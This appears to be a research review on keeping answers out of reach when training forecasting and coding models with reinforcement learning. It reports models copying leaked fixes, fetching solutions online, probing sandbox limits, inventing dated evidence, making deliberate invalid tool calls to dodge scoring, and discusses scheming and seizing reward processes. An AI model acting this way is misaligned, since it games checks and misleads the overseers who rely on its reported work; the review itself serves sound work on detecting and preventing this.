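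All 12 models that Ye and colleagues tested forecast better when they had tools to research questions in *Forecast-Dojo*'s archive. The best, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, improved from 0.650 to 0.554, or to 0.546 when it could keep notes between dates. The market did better still, at 0.498. The researchers also trained a smaller model to imitate a larger one's research, which improved its score from 0.924 to 0.749. That is a large gain, but the model started from a very poor score and ended only slightly better than spreading the probability evenly.

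### Hiding the market price

A forecaster at the time could have looked up a market price from before the cutoff, so the price isn't a leak. It is usually the best single piece of evidence, but trainers hide it because a model that copies it earns a high reward without doing any research.

Afifi and colleagues tested models with and without the price. With it, every model had a Brier score between 0.186 and 0.215, close to the crowd's 0.189. Hiding the price worsened the score by 0.055 to 0.075 for the four commercial models and by about 0.04 for their own model, both before and after training. These effects are several times larger than any improvement they saw from training. A comparison in which only one model can see the price would therefore be weak evidence of which is the better forecaster.

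When the market price was hidden, Afifi and colleagues' trained model scored 0.254 on 265 held-out questions, where lower is better. Claude Opus 4.5, by then no longer Anthropic's newest model, scored 0.256, and the other three models scored 0.019 to 0.032 worse than the trained model. All five did worse than answering 50% to every question, which would have scored 0.250, although Afifi and colleagues present the result as finishing ahead of the frontier. The trained model and Opus were further behind that baseline on the 104 questions with market prices between 0.30 and 0.70, scoring 0.274 and 0.281.

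Training improved the model in other ways. Its calibration error fell from 0.185 to 0.128, and it submitted a forecast almost every time, up from 79% of the time. The reward directly encourages submission, since failing to submit scores 0.55 and a forecast of 50% scores 0.75. The number of searches per question fell from 3.8 to 2.25. Afifi and colleagues interpret this as more disciplined use of evidence, but the model may also have learned that searching rarely helps, because the filter often returns nothing. *AlphaBet* is stronger evidence that outcome rewards can teach a model to do research, because other models also forecast better from the articles its agent found.

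Blocking market websites doesn't remove every price, since other pages quote them. Levy's main experiment used the current market price as the target instead of the outcome, and gave the models summaries of relevant news. Of 1,024 summaries, one contained the exact price and seven contained figures close to it. These eight were under 1% of the total, but in them the model could copy the answer, whereas a quoted price is only a strong hint when the target is the outcome.

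### Training a model not to use what it remembers

None of these filters can remove an outcome from the model's memory. A trainer can avoid that problem by using events from after the release date, but sometimes needs older ones, such as the market crash of 2020. *TEMPO* is a method for training a model to reason only from what someone could have known at the cutoff.

For each question, the model writes 12 answers. Each contains a list of evidence with a source date for every item, an argument that cites the list, and a prediction. A second model checks the dates and corrects implausible ones, such as a June date for a company's full-year results. A program then counts the items dated after the cutoff.

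The reward depends on accuracy only if all 12 answers in the group are clean, meaning free of late items. Otherwise, an answer with *n* late items gets exp(−0.5*n*), which is 1 for none, 0.61 for one and 0.37 for two, apart from small bonuses for clean answers with good evidence. Zhang and Stadie chose this over a weighted sum of the two goals because accuracy varies more between answers and would outweigh the penalty. Even if each answer independently has just a 5% chance of containing a late item, only 54% of groups will be clean.

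The tests had two Qwen models rank stocks, predict athletes' salaries and predict court rulings. When the models were only instructed to respect the cutoff, 2.1% to 12.7% of the evidence came from after it. Training reduced this to between 0.6% and 3.7%. Accuracy rose in five of the six combinations of model and task. It fell from 0.690 to 0.630 when the newer model ranked stocks, as would be expected if late information had been helping it.

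They also tried giving the untrained models search results with a strict date filter. For the older model, this raised the share of late evidence on salaries from 8.1% to 18.2%. For a stock question with a December 2019 cutoff, the search results included a company's spending in the third quarter of 2025. A slower method, which searches to check each claim and then rewrites the answer, left less late evidence than *TEMPO* in five of the six cases. It needs at least five model calls and about ten searches per question, while the trained model answers in one call.

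The main limitation of *TEMPO* is that it checks only the evidence the model states. A model could recall which stocks did well, list harmless facts from before the cutoff and give the right ranking. Once the group is clean, that answer earns the highest reward, so the method may train a model to hide its use of memory.

The test results can't rule this out. On stocks, the trained models scored 0.625 and 0.630, where random ranking would give 0.5. Zhang and Stadie interpret these scores as genuine prediction, because models scored only 0.476 and 0.497 on events too recent for them to remember. But they tested only the untrained models on those events. Testing the trained models on them too would show whether they still score higher when they can't remember the outcomes.

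The stated evidence may also be false, because the checker assesses whether a date is plausible, not whether the claim is true. Items without a date count as clean. On the same stock question, the checker passed both the untrained model's claim that Occidental Petroleum's revenue fell 14% in the third quarter of 2019 and the trained model's claim that it rose 10%.

An early version of the reward worsened the model's tendency to invent facts. Within 50 training steps, the model was making vague claims with safe dates, and the share of its evidence that it used in its argument had dropped from 88% to 53%. Zhang and Stadie responded by scaling the accuracy reward by how many items of evidence the answer lists, how many it cites and how long the argument is. These checks stopped the evidence lists from shrinking, but an invented fact with an early date still satisfies all of them.

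## Preparing coding tasks whose solution already exists

Trainers can ask forecasting questions before anyone knows the answer, but they usually build coding tasks from bugs that someone has already fixed, because the fix comes with tests they can use to decide the reward. They then have to keep the model from finding the fix.

### How the task works

*One to More, More to One* (Zhao, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes two groups of tests. The first contains hidden tests that fail until the bug is fixed. The second contains tests that already pass and must keep passing, which guards against repairs that break something else. The model earns the reward only if every test in both groups passes.

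Before using a task, the trainer confirms that both groups of tests give the expected results with and without the published fix. In *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), the Chinese company Xiaomi describes repeating this check eight times to exclude tests with unstable results. Where the original bug report is too vague, Xiaomi has a language model write a new description from the published fix. The model is told to omit details that would reveal the solution, but the description can still include them.

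### Where the fix survives

There are copies of the fix besides the later versions left in a project's stored history. Building the fixed version to check the tests can leave compiled files and logs, and the machine may hold an installed copy of the same software. The fix is also on the internet, on the project's site and in every later release.

In *Avalon-M1*, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) trained teams of cooperating agents on 147 environments, which they audited throughout the run. They had to fix 14 that let agents recover a solution from the surroundings. Sixty environments returned some form of the reference answer in feedback, error messages or other data the model could read. One set of coding tasks listed the hidden tests by name after each failed submission. In an openly available set of MiMo coding tasks, 519 of 2,698 still had the finished implementation in the stored project.

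### What models did during training

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *MACO-RL*, trained a model on several kinds of task at once, including writing new features for existing projects. In one early run, the model copied an exposed solution in 12.33% of all rollouts on the feature tasks and in 42.84% of the rewarded ones. Rollouts that copied were therefore about five times as likely to be rewarded as those that didn't. The researchers then removed the leaks they had identified, but they don't report a copying rate for later runs.

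Removing later versions of a project may only lead the model to look for the solution elsewhere. After Zarov and colleagues removed them from one set of tasks, agents in 24 of 66 sessions fetched the project or its fix from the internet. Those sessions scored 0.58 on average, compared with 0.05 for the rest, and earned about 87% of all the reward in the sample. This isn't a controlled comparison, because the agents chose whether to fetch, but a gap that wide leaves little doubt that they were being rewarded for fetching. In another set of tasks, 11 of the 19 perfect scores came from network fetches.

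Xiaomi saw similar behaviour in early experiments with its MiMo models. In some rollouts the model read the fix in a newer release of the software, and in others it found the fix in the project's online discussions. For the final run, Xiaomi cleaned the environments, restricted the network and gave zero reward to any rollout in which a grading model confirmed copying. The share of rollouts with confirmed copying stayed below 2% throughout. Each update used about 25,000 rollouts, so even 1% would be about 250.

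### Searching for a fix that isn't there

Gui tested what models do when they have no existing solution to find. He took 20 hard tasks from a private collection, drawn from the Linux kernel, the video software FFmpeg and the compiler project LLVM. He removed later versions of the code from the stored history, blocked the network and let the models read files but not change them. Eight models attempted each task three times, as did Claude Opus 4.8, which he reports separately as a baseline.

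Nearly every model looked for the fix anyway. Gui grades the attempts by how far they go beyond what an engineer could legitimately access. In the mildest, the model looks for later versions in the project's history or online. In more serious ones, it tries to recover deleted versions from the underlying storage. In the most serious, it searches the rest of the machine for a newer copy or the hidden tests, or probes the limits of the isolated environment.

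On one kernel task, a DeepSeek model reasoned that benchmarks often copy a whole project and may leave the fix inside. It searched the history, tried the network and looked through the disk, then gave up and planned its own repair. Suspicious behaviour varied widely between models. On the ten FFmpeg and LLVM tasks, Gui recorded it on nine for MiniMax M3.1 Flash and on one for Kimi K2.7 Code. For Claude Opus 4.8, he recorded one case in all 20 tasks. In both that case and Kimi's, the model inspected installed packages to repair a build system, which Gui considers ordinary engineering.

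No model searched for the existing fix on two of the easiest tasks, correcting an email address in a copyright notice and adding a label to an image format. More models tended to search on harder tasks. Gui measures difficulty by how much the reward varies between attempts, but this is imperfect because a task that every attempt fails shows no variation, just like one that every attempt passes. The read-only setup may also have encouraged searching, since a model that was stuck couldn't try out a repair. The instructions he describes don't forbid looking for an existing fix.

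### Is it a learned shortcut?

Gui argues that models learn this behaviour in training environments that leak the answer. The training runs above make that plausible, because copying often earned reward, and Liu and colleagues had already seen searches for later history become more common during a run. Gui also gave every model the same tools and instructions, so the differences in behaviour must come from the models.

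But those differences needn't come from leaky environments. Models are trained on a lot of text by developers, who often check whether a newer version has fixed their problem. People have also publicly discussed this flaw in coding benchmarks since 2025. A capable model could infer that a fix probably exists and look for it, even if it had never been rewarded for doing so.

MiMo-V2.6-Flash doesn't fit Gui's explanation neatly. Xiaomi describes extensive cleaning before the final run, yet Gui recorded suspicious behaviour by this model on four of the ten FFmpeg and LLVM tasks. Some leaks may have survived, as they did in the 519 tasks that Zarov and colleagues found, although it isn't established that Xiaomi used those tasks in this run. The model may also have learned this behaviour in earlier training.

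Another possibility is that training in clean environments does little to remove the habit. Xiaomi's grader gives zero only when a patch depends on a leaked or external answer. If the model searches for the fix, finds nothing and then repairs the bug itself, it keeps the reward. GRPO then reinforces the whole rollout, including the useless search.

A proper test of Gui's claim would train two copies of one model on the same tasks for the same time, one with the fixes accessible and the other with them removed. Both copies would then attempt new projects containing no fix. If Gui is right, only the first copy would search more than the original model. If both searched more, the cause would be something else in the training, such as a general reward for persistence. If neither changed, the habit would probably predate this stage.

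The researchers would need to repeat the experiment several times and vary the share of leaky tasks to see whether the habit grows with it. They could also continue training the first copy in clean environments to find out whether the habit fades, which matters to anyone who starts from a model someone else trained.

### Five safeguards and their gaps

Xiaomi deletes later versions from the project's stored history, along with build logs, leftover patches, compiled copies of the project and caches that could contain the solution. It keeps the earlier history, which engineers use, and the software the project needs. This doesn't remove copies of the solution online, and it's easy to overlook a copy elsewhere on the machine.

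A trainer can also avoid published fixes by using newly invented tasks. In *FrogNano* (Kim, Shi and colleagues, 2026), a language model invented problems in real projects and wrote the fixes and hidden tests. Training a small model on about 300 of these tasks raised its score on the benchmark SWE-bench Verified from 39.4% to 49.1%. Training it instead on about 300 real tasks, selected for suitable difficulty, raised the score to 48.0%. At this scale, invented tasks therefore worked at least as well as real ones, but the trainer still has to keep the generated fixes away from the model being trained.

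**Restricting the network.** Blocking all access is safest, but many tasks require downloading other software first. Zarov and colleagues allow this during setup and tighten the rules before the agent's first command. Their system checks the site, page and type of each request, because a permitted package service may also distribute later versions of the project itself. *IQuest-Q1* (IQuest Research, 2026) describes intercepting forbidden actions and telling the agent they were blocked, so that it can continue with the task. None of this stops an agent from finding a copy of the solution already on the machine.

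**The hidden tests should run in a fresh copy of the project.** The trainer keeps the tests outside the model's environment until the model submits its patch, then applies the patch to the fresh copy and runs the tests there. The model can't read the tests in advance, and any changes it made to test files don't count. The result sent back to the model should leave out the test names. This step can't detect copying, because a copied fix passes the hidden tests just as an original one does.

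Xiaomi had an agent attack the prepared environments to find remaining leaks, starting with examples of leaks from earlier experiments. The agent found many leaks that neither the earlier training nor the cleaning had revealed. Xiaomi repeated the cleaning and the attacks until the agent could no longer succeed in any environment. That result depends on the agent's skill, and the model in training may become better at finding leaks than the agent was.

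**Reviewing the rollouts.** Every one to three days, Zarov and colleagues checked 10,000 to 100,000 sessions for known signs of copying and for suspicious clusters of identical scores. They also reconstructed the three best submissions in each environment to see what the code really did. They found many kinds of leak this way before anyone noticed them in the environment's code. But the model may already have trained on the copied answers by the time a review finds the leak. Careful review also takes a lot of compute. For Xiaomi's larger model, grading, which included judging the quality of patches, took 12.7% of the compute used for reinforcement learning.

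A model that memorised the fix in pretraining can get past all five safeguards without searching for anything. As with forecasting questions, the remedy is to use bugs whose fixes appeared after the model's release.

### Where research ends

Gui rules out information that dates from after the project's starting version or contains the answer. He allows routine reading of the full history, even if it happens to turn up a later fix. The same action can therefore be honest or dishonest depending on what the model was looking for, and the best evidence of that is often its written reasoning. But a trainer who penalises what the model writes about its intentions may teach it to stop writing about them.

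Kim and colleagues check for cheating in two stages. An automatic search for suspicious actions, such as inspecting stored versions or editing tests, flagged 21.3% of rollouts. Three language models then voted on the flagged rollouts and confirmed attempted cheating in 2.5% of all rollouts, fewer than one in eight of those flagged. As the model's benchmark score rose from 49.1% to 61.5%, the rate of confirmed attempts stayed at or below 3%, and no attempt succeeded.

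That low rate doesn't contradict Gui's finding that nearly every model made an attempt. Most of the confirmed attempts in *FrogNano* were efforts to weaken the tests, which Gui's read-only setup ruled out. The counting methods also differ. Gui records whether a behaviour appeared in any of three runs of a task, so a behaviour present in 3% of rollouts would show up in about 9% of his results.

A workable rule for training is that the model may use anything that was available at the cutoff. On 3 March 2024, an engineer could have read the project's history up to that day, the manuals for other software it uses, and the comments under the bug report. Using a correct solution proposed in one of those comments is therefore research, while reading the fix of 12 March, or a later release that contains it, is answer retrieval.

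The rule is too strict in also banning later manuals for unrelated software, which rarely reveal the fix. Zarov and colleagues take a more practical approach, allowing what the task needs but blocking access to the task's own code and copies of it. The instructions should state which sources are forbidden, as Xiaomi's do. Gui cites audits in which naming these sources made models less likely to look for a published fix. Without such an instruction, a model that looks for one is doing what many users would want.

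### Score it zero or drop it

Once a reviewer has confirmed that a rollout copied the fix, the trainer can set its reward to zero, as Xiaomi does, or exclude it from training, as IQuest does. Suppose that of four rollouts, one repairs the bug honestly, one copies the fix and two fail. Under GRPO without division by the standard deviation, the advantages are:

| Treatment of the copy | Honest success | Copied fix | Each honest failure |
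|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the reward of 1 | +0.50 | +0.50 | −0.50 |
| Set the reward to 0 | +0.75 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| Drop the rollout | +0.67 | No update | −0.33 |

When the evidence is clear that a rollout copied the existing solution, scoring it zero is better than dropping it, because a zero discourages copying and dropping the rollout only avoids encouraging it. When the evidence is doubtful, dropping the rollout is safer, because a mistake by the reviewer then wastes an honest repair instead of punishing it.

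On the hardest tasks, setting a copied fix's reward to zero has the same effect as dropping it. If the copy is the only success among the four attempts, either treatment leaves the remaining rewards equal, so there is no update. Yet Gui saw the most searching on these tasks. To discourage copying there, the trainer would have to score it below an honest failure. With a reward of −1, the copy gets an advantage of −0.75 and each honest failure gets +0.25. This makes a false accusation more harmful, and it also reinforces three failed repairs.

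A search that finds nothing needs different treatment, because the repair that follows may be entirely the model's own work. Setting the whole reward to zero would punish the repair along with the search. Xiaomi's method for handling malformed tool calls could separate the two. When a successful rollout contains such a call, the update gives that part no positive credit and reinforces the rest. Trainers could treat a forbidden search the same way, so the model learns from the repair without learning to search first.

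## Collecting labels that arrive late in live environments

When a trainer asks a model about events that haven't happened yet, the trainer has no answers to hide from it. But the trainer has to store each rollout, match it to its outcome hours or months later, and decide what to do if the outcome never arrives.

### FutureWorld's daily cycle

FutureWorld, the live system that Han and colleagues released in April 2026, keeps the wait for labels to about a day. It collects upcoming events from 72 websites and uses fixed templates to turn them into yes-or-no questions, such as whether the highest temperature in Dallas on 18 April will be between 84 and 85°F. A language model removes questions that are unsafe, trivial or impossible to settle from public evidence. About 2,047 questions a day remain, and the system keeps 500, balanced across subjects.

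At 20:00, the model answers each question four times, running at least one web search before it gives a probability. At 20:30 the next day, the system fetches the outcomes through a separate resolver for each source and rewards each stored rollout with its negative Brier score. GRPO then updates the model. A rollout that doesn't end in a valid probability gets −1, the lowest possible reward.

Han and colleagues ran this cycle for eight days on three open-weight models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. They tested the original and all eight daily versions of each model on the same 500 questions. Accuracy generally rose from one version to the next, while the Brier score and calibration error fell. On a separate benchmark that included multiple-choice and numerical questions, all three models did better after training and sometimes beat OpenAI's GPT-5.4 with web search.

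The steady improvement is good evidence that day-old rewards can train a forecaster, but it isn't clear what the models learned. Models this small may gain a lot just by learning to give a valid probability every time. The search tool doesn't block prediction markets, so the models may also have learned to find a market price and copy it. The 500 test questions came from a single day and shared its weather, markets and news, which makes them weaker evidence than 500 unrelated questions.

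### Live questions that have already settled

FutureWorld's schedule prevents leaks only if each event is decided after the model answers. But the system chooses questions by when it expects to retrieve the outcome, which may be well after the event. A football match that ended at 19:00 could still qualify afterwards if the source website posts its results the next morning.

A question can also settle before its deadline. If the temperature in Dallas reaches 87°F at noon, the answer to the 84–85°F question is already "no", although the official figure comes out later. FutureWorld's benchmark prompts tell the model not to worry about an apparent time conflict in a question because time zones may explain it, but such a conflict can also be a sign that the event is over.

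A question that is open when the batch starts at 20:00 may still settle before the last search, because 500 questions with four rollouts each take time to run. The trainer should therefore record when each rollout ends and exclude any question whose event could settle before then. Searching separately for the answers when the batch finishes would catch some of the remaining cases.

### When labels go missing

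Over five days, FutureWorld failed to retrieve an outcome for an average of 35.65% of its questions, because some sources published late and some events were postponed or cancelled. The system tries once to retrieve each outcome and discards the question if that fails. At 500 questions a day, it loses about 178 questions and 713 rollouts daily. Han and colleagues acknowledge this waste, and for their benchmark they allow an extra day, which lets them resolve more questions.

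Biased labels would be a worse problem than wasted questions. Suppose 40% of a day's questions end in "yes", and sources are quicker to report that something happened than that it didn't. By 20:30 the system finds 80% of the "yes" outcomes but only 50% of the "no" outcomes. It then has labels for 62% of the questions, close to FutureWorld's actual 64%, but 52% of those labels are "yes". A model trained on them would learn to overestimate the probability of "yes". Han and colleagues don't report whether their missing questions differ from the rest, but a trainer could check by looking up the outcomes of a sample of them a week later.

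The bias can be much larger when questions stay open for weeks. Suppose each question in a set asks whether an event will happen within ten weeks, and the event has a 5% chance of happening each week until it does. The probability of "yes" is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. But "yes" labels can arrive in any week, while "no" labels arrive only at the end.

| Time since asking | Questions with a label | Share of those labels that are "yes" |
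|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 5% | 100% |
| 5 weeks | 23% | 100% |
| 9 weeks | 37% | 100% |
| 10 weeks | 100% | 40% |

If the trainer uses only the questions labeled within five weeks, the model gets its best score by answering 100% every time.

Keeping every question doesn't fully remove the bias if the trainer uses each label as soon as it arrives. If the trainer adds the same number of new questions every week, the share of "yes" labels settles at 40% after ten weeks. If that number grows by 10% a week, the share settles at 53%, because many "yes" labels come from recent, larger batches, while every "no" comes from a batch that is ten weeks old.

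The remedy is to let a question's scheduled deadline determine when it enters training, regardless of when its label arrives. If a question due in week ten resolves as "yes" in week two, the trainer holds it until week ten and uses it with the rest of its batch. Paleka and colleagues' rule for past questions has the same effect. It requires that the trainer could have confirmed any of the possible answers by now. Because some outcomes are published late, the trainer also needs a fixed grace period after the deadline, during which it repeatedly tries to fetch the outcome.

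Advertisers have a related problem when they train models to predict whether someone who clicks on an advert will buy the product, because a person who hasn't bought it yet may still do so next week. *Real Negatives Matter* (2021) uses the term "fake negative" for a purchase that comes after the trainer has stopped waiting but within the period that counts. A shorter wait gives fresher data but more fake negatives. Counting late purchases as "no" makes the model's predictions too low, whereas dropping unresolved forecasting questions makes them too high.

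### Failing in a way that avoids a score

A forecasting model usually can't affect which labels go missing, but a coding agent sometimes can. In March 2026, Jackson and colleagues described two cases from Cursor's live training of Composer. In each training cycle, which takes about five hours, Cursor collects billions of tokens from users' interactions, then updates, tests and releases the model.

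In a test against the previous version, the measure of edits that stayed in users' code rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and response time fell by 10.3%. The first two measures are probably close to what the training rewards, so they are stronger evidence that training raised its target than that users' software improved.

Composer uses tool calls to read files and run commands. Cursor originally discarded any training example that contained an invalid call. Composer then learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, and so avoided a negative reward.

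Suppose, for example, that the reward is +1 for success and −1 for failure, and the average across all tasks is +0.4. On a hard task with a 20% chance of success, a genuine attempt has an average reward of −0.6. This is 1.0 below the overall average, so training makes genuine attempts at such tasks less likely. Training never penalises a broken call, because the trainer discards it, so broken calls can take up some of the probability that genuine attempts lose. The model only needs to predict, before the user has seen anything, that the task will probably go badly.

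Cursor fixed this by including broken calls as negative examples. In this example they would score −1, worse than the −0.6 expected from a genuine attempt. FutureWorld's reward of −1 for an invalid probability closes the same loophole, since even an uninformed forecast of 50% scores −0.25.

Jackson and colleagues describe the broken calls as deliberate but give no figures. Hard tasks may also cause more broken calls by accident, and discarding those examples would remove the pressure to correct them. If broken calls became more common during training on tasks of equal difficulty, that would suggest the model had learned to avoid being scored. The fix is the same whether the broken calls are learned or accidental.

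The other case was harder to fix. Part of Composer's reward depended on the edits it made, so it learned to put off risky edits by asking the user questions, since it couldn't be penalised for code it hadn't written. Cursor couldn't simply penalise questions, because asking is the right response to an unclear request. Through monitoring, Cursor noticed that the editing rate was falling, and it changed the reward to stop a decline that would otherwise have continued. It hasn't published the new formula. One option would be to give each question the same reward as the edit that eventually follows it. A question that leads to a better edit would then earn more than one that only delays a bad edit.

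Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is harder to get away with in live training because real users notice when their problem isn't solved, whereas a model that cheats in a simulation gets a higher score. But users can only penalise what they notice before the label time. Composer's users currently respond within about an hour, so a fault that appears a month later has no effect on that reward.

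### Rewarding at once from a proxy

In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) measured how much an early rating can miss. They trained two versions of a shopping assistant that could see product features hidden from the customer. For one version, simulated customers rated the conversation as soon as they made a decision. For the other, they rated it after learning whether the product they bought met their requirements. The researchers then had 200 people use the assistants.

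| Result with real users | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction before learning the outcome (1–5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after learning the outcome (1–5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Value of the decision (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

A purchase that didn't meet the customer's requirement had a value of −1, and buying nothing had a value of 0. Customers were about equally satisfied with both assistants at first, so the trainer couldn't have used immediate ratings to identify which one was misleading customers. In one example, a model trained on immediate ratings falsely described two products as having 8K resolution.

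Liang and colleagues didn't have to wait for real purchases during training, because a language model simulated what happened next. The simulation was easy because the product's features were already on record. It would not work as well for the dividend question, because a simulated announcement would be another forecast.

Trainers of forecasting models can use a rubric as a proxy, with a grader scoring each rollout straight away against a list of criteria for good research. *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* (2026) points out that an outcome reward can favour a lucky guess over a well-supported forecast that turns out wrong. Rubrics avoid this, but it is unclear how to choose the criteria or divide the credit across a long investigation. Echo, a live training system from UniPat AI, uses rubric rewards. Han and colleagues object that such rewards are only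 indirectly tied to accuracy. A trainer can check how serious this problem is by waiting for some outcomes and testing whether rollouts with higher rubric scores also made better forecasts.

### Waiting for the outcome

Storing forecasts until their outcomes are known is simple. *OpenFinGym* (Zhang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) describes a set of financial tasks with a permanent ledger that records each forecast and its resolution time. After that time, a program fetches the price or outcome and computes the reward. The paper's training experiments used tasks with withheld test data, so they don't show how well a model learns from rewards that arrive much later.

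The harder problem is that the rollouts go stale. Methods such as GRPO work best *on-policy*, when the model being updated is the one that produced the rollouts. Jackson and colleagues value Cursor's five-hour cycle because it keeps training on-policy or nearly so. They expect older data to make training harder and more likely to push a behaviour past the point where it helps. At Cursor's pace, a label that took ten weeks would arrive up to 336 model versions after the rollout.

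FutureWorld's delay is short enough to do little harm. If its schedule runs exactly as described, the model answers Tuesday's questions half an hour before it trains on Monday's outcomes. After the first update, the model therefore always trains on rollouts from its previous version.

A standard correction weights an old rollout by how likely the current model is to produce it, relative to the old model. This works poorly for long rollouts because the weight is a product over every token (a word or part of a word). If the current model gives each of 1,000 tokens 1% less probability than the old model did, the weight is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 1/23,000, and the rollout has almost no effect on the update. GRPO applies the ratio to each token separately and limits its effect, which keeps the update stable but corrects only part of the mismatch between the two models.

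The trainer could instead save the question and the pages that the old model found, then ask the current model to forecast from them once the outcome is known. The rollouts would be fresh, but the task would be a replay, so the model would practise interpreting evidence but not searching for it. Its recent training might also have revealed the answer. Paleka and colleagues warn of this, giving the example of a model trained on who will win an election and then asked who will win the primaries.

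### Paying first and correcting later

A trainer can also reward a rollout immediately, using a best guess, and then revise the reward as better information arrives. Training doesn't have to pause, and the final reward still depends on the outcome.

Advertising has long used a version of this. *Follow the Prophet* (2021) describes a method by Ktena and colleagues that immediately labels every click "no purchase". If a purchase follows, the system adds a copy of the example labeled "purchase". With 100 clicks and 40 purchases, this produces 140 examples, and only 29% are labeled "purchase". Ktena and colleagues correct for the extra negatives. Here, dividing the 40 positive examples by the 100 negative ones recovers the true rate of 40%.

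With outcome rewards, the trainer can pay the difference. Let r₀ be a forecast's reward if the answer is "no", r₁ its reward if the answer is "yes", and q the probability of "yes". The trainer pays r₀ at once and, if the event happens, adds r₁ − r₀. The expected total is

r₀ + q(r₁ − r₀) = (1 − q)r₀ + qr₁,

which is the same as the expected reward from waiting. For the four forecasts on the dividend question from earlier, a provisional "no" followed by the announcement gives these advantages:

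| Forecast | Provisional advantage | Correction | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | −0.385 | +0.600 | +0.215 |
| 70% | −0.065 | +0.200 | +0.135 |
| 60% | +0.065 | 0 | +0.065 |
| 20% | +0.385 | −0.800 | −0.415 |

The totals are the same as those the trainer would have calculated by waiting. Dividing by the standard deviation would break this match, because the provisional and final rewards have different spreads. Even without the division, the effect on the model differs slightly, because the model trains towards low forecasts before the announcement and the correction then uses rollouts from an older version of the model.

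A better first guess means smaller corrections. In the ten-week example, a question that is still open after five weeks has a 23% chance of ending in "yes". Giving a reward of 0.77r₀ + 0.23r₁ then, instead of r₀ alone, is correct on average. Wang and Zhang (2023), in *Unbiased Delayed Feedback Label Correction for Conversion Rate Prediction*, train a second model to estimate such probabilities for adverts and prove that the corrected training loss equals, on average, the loss with the true labels. In practice, this depends on how accurate the second model's estimates are.

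Provisional rewards are riskier when an agent knows its work has failed, because it keeps the reward until someone finds out. The delay also gives an agent with access to the measurement time to alter it. A forecaster that can't affect the event or its label has neither opportunity.

### How far ahead the model learns to plan

A later label time may also change how far ahead a model plans. In *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith asks whether longer training episodes make a model more likely to care about what happens after the episode ends. He treats such goals as necessary for scheming, in which a model plays along with training to gain power later. He defines an episode as the period over which training penalises a model for ignoring the consequences of its actions. By that definition, a ten-minute rollout labelled ten weeks later can be a ten-week episode.

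Waiting weeks for a label gives the model more to plan for only if its actions can change the reward during those weeks. A forecast of the temperature in Dallas doesn't affect the weather, so a longer wait adds nothing to plan for. An agent that changes a company's software or advises its managers can affect its reward long after the rollout ends.

Carlsmith's main argument against expecting goals that reach beyond the episode applies to short and long episodes alike. Training can't directly reward a model for having goals about anything after the last consequence that affects its reward, and it penalises a model that sacrifices reward for something later. He still thinks longer episodes raise the risk somewhat, because they teach a model to reason about distant consequences, though he calls part of this a hazy intuition. A more concrete concern is that a model whose only goal is reward has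 more options in a month-long episode than in a five-minute one. For example, it could support an attempt to seize control of the reward process if doing so would increase its reward within the month.

Using a proxy doesn't necessarily keep the model's goals short-term. Suppose the trainer rewards a short task according to how much an assessor expects it to raise next year's profits. The model may learn to impress the assessor, or it may come to pursue next year's profits, which is a goal beyond the episode. Carlsmith adds that an assessor's guess is less precise than a real outcome. The assessor may see that a plan will probably make the company successful in three years but be unable to tell whether it will also harm other people.

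Provisional rewards could have the longest horizon of all if the trainer can revise them indefinitely. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* distinguishes schemers from models that seek influence through deployment, or something close to its cause, for its own sake. Open-ended corrections would make that distinction matter less, because even a model that only wanted reward would have a reason to care who controls the reward system next year.

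These arguments are conceptual, and measuring the size of the effect would take an experiment that varied only the label time. Until then, waiting seems reasonable for forecasts that can't influence events, at least when they settle within days. For agents that act in the world, a fixed final date for corrections would limit the horizon. The trainer can still use faults found after that date to improve the tests for future tasks, without changing the rewards for old ones.

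### Outcomes that come too late

Trainers can't wait for the answers to questions about 2050. In *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023) propose a way to pay forecasters without observing the outcome. The forecasters report one at a time, and each sees all the earlier reports. After every report, the market closes with a fixed probability. If that probability is 5%, a market that never runs out of forecasters gets 20 reports on average. The market then uses the final forecast in place of the outcome, because the last forecaster has seen the most information.

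The market pays each forecaster for improving on the previous report, measured against the final forecast. If the previous report was 50%, the next is 70% and the final forecast is 80%, the expected log penalty falls from 0.693 to 0.526, and the forecaster earns 0.167. Exaggerating to 90% would have earned only 0.148.

The last few forecasters get a flat fee instead, because someone reporting just before the end could otherwise profit by misleading the final forecaster. The more independent evidence other people add after a report, the less that report can influence the final forecast.

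Srinivasan and colleagues prove that honest reporting is an equilibrium, so a forecaster who expects everyone else to be honest does best by being honest too. The proof assumes that forecasters are rational, start with the same beliefs, and care only about their expected payment. It also assumes that their private evidence is independent given the outcome and that there are enough informed forecasters.

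Copies of one language model are unlikely to meet the independence condition, because they share the same training and often find the same pages. If they all repeat the starting forecast, they earn no reward, as Srinivasan and colleagues intend. But if the first copy reads a false report and moves the forecast from 50% to 90%, and the others read the same report and agree, the first copy earns 0.368, the same as if the report had been true. Using models from different developers, with different sources, would make the evidence more independent. A trainer could estimate how often shared mistakes still occur by running the same market on questions that settle within a week and comparing its final forecasts with the outcomes.

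## Scoring so that settled facts earn nothing

Even with careful scheduling, some questions are settled before the model answers them, and any proper score then rewards the model for finding the answer. The trainer can make the reward also depend on something besides the forecast and the outcome, such as when the model answered or what a market predicted at the time. The trainer can test any such design by checking whether a rollout that looked up the answer still outscores one that didn't on the same question.

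### Paying for each improvement

Say the model can revise its forecast on the dividend question, and the trainer rewards each improvement in the log score. The model starts at 50%. On Tuesday morning it reads that profits are up and moves to 60%. The company announces the dividend at 16:00 that day, and on Wednesday the model finds the announcement and answers 99%.

| Change in forecast | Reward |
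|---|---|
| 50% to 60%, from research | ln(0.60/0.50) = 0.18 |
| 60% to 99%, from the announcement | ln(0.99/0.60) = 0.50 |
| Total | ln(0.99/0.50) = 0.68 |

The lookup accounts for nearly three quarters of the total. The model could have skipped the research and still earned 0.68 by staying at 50% until Wednesday and then answering 99%, because the intermediate forecasts cancel out.

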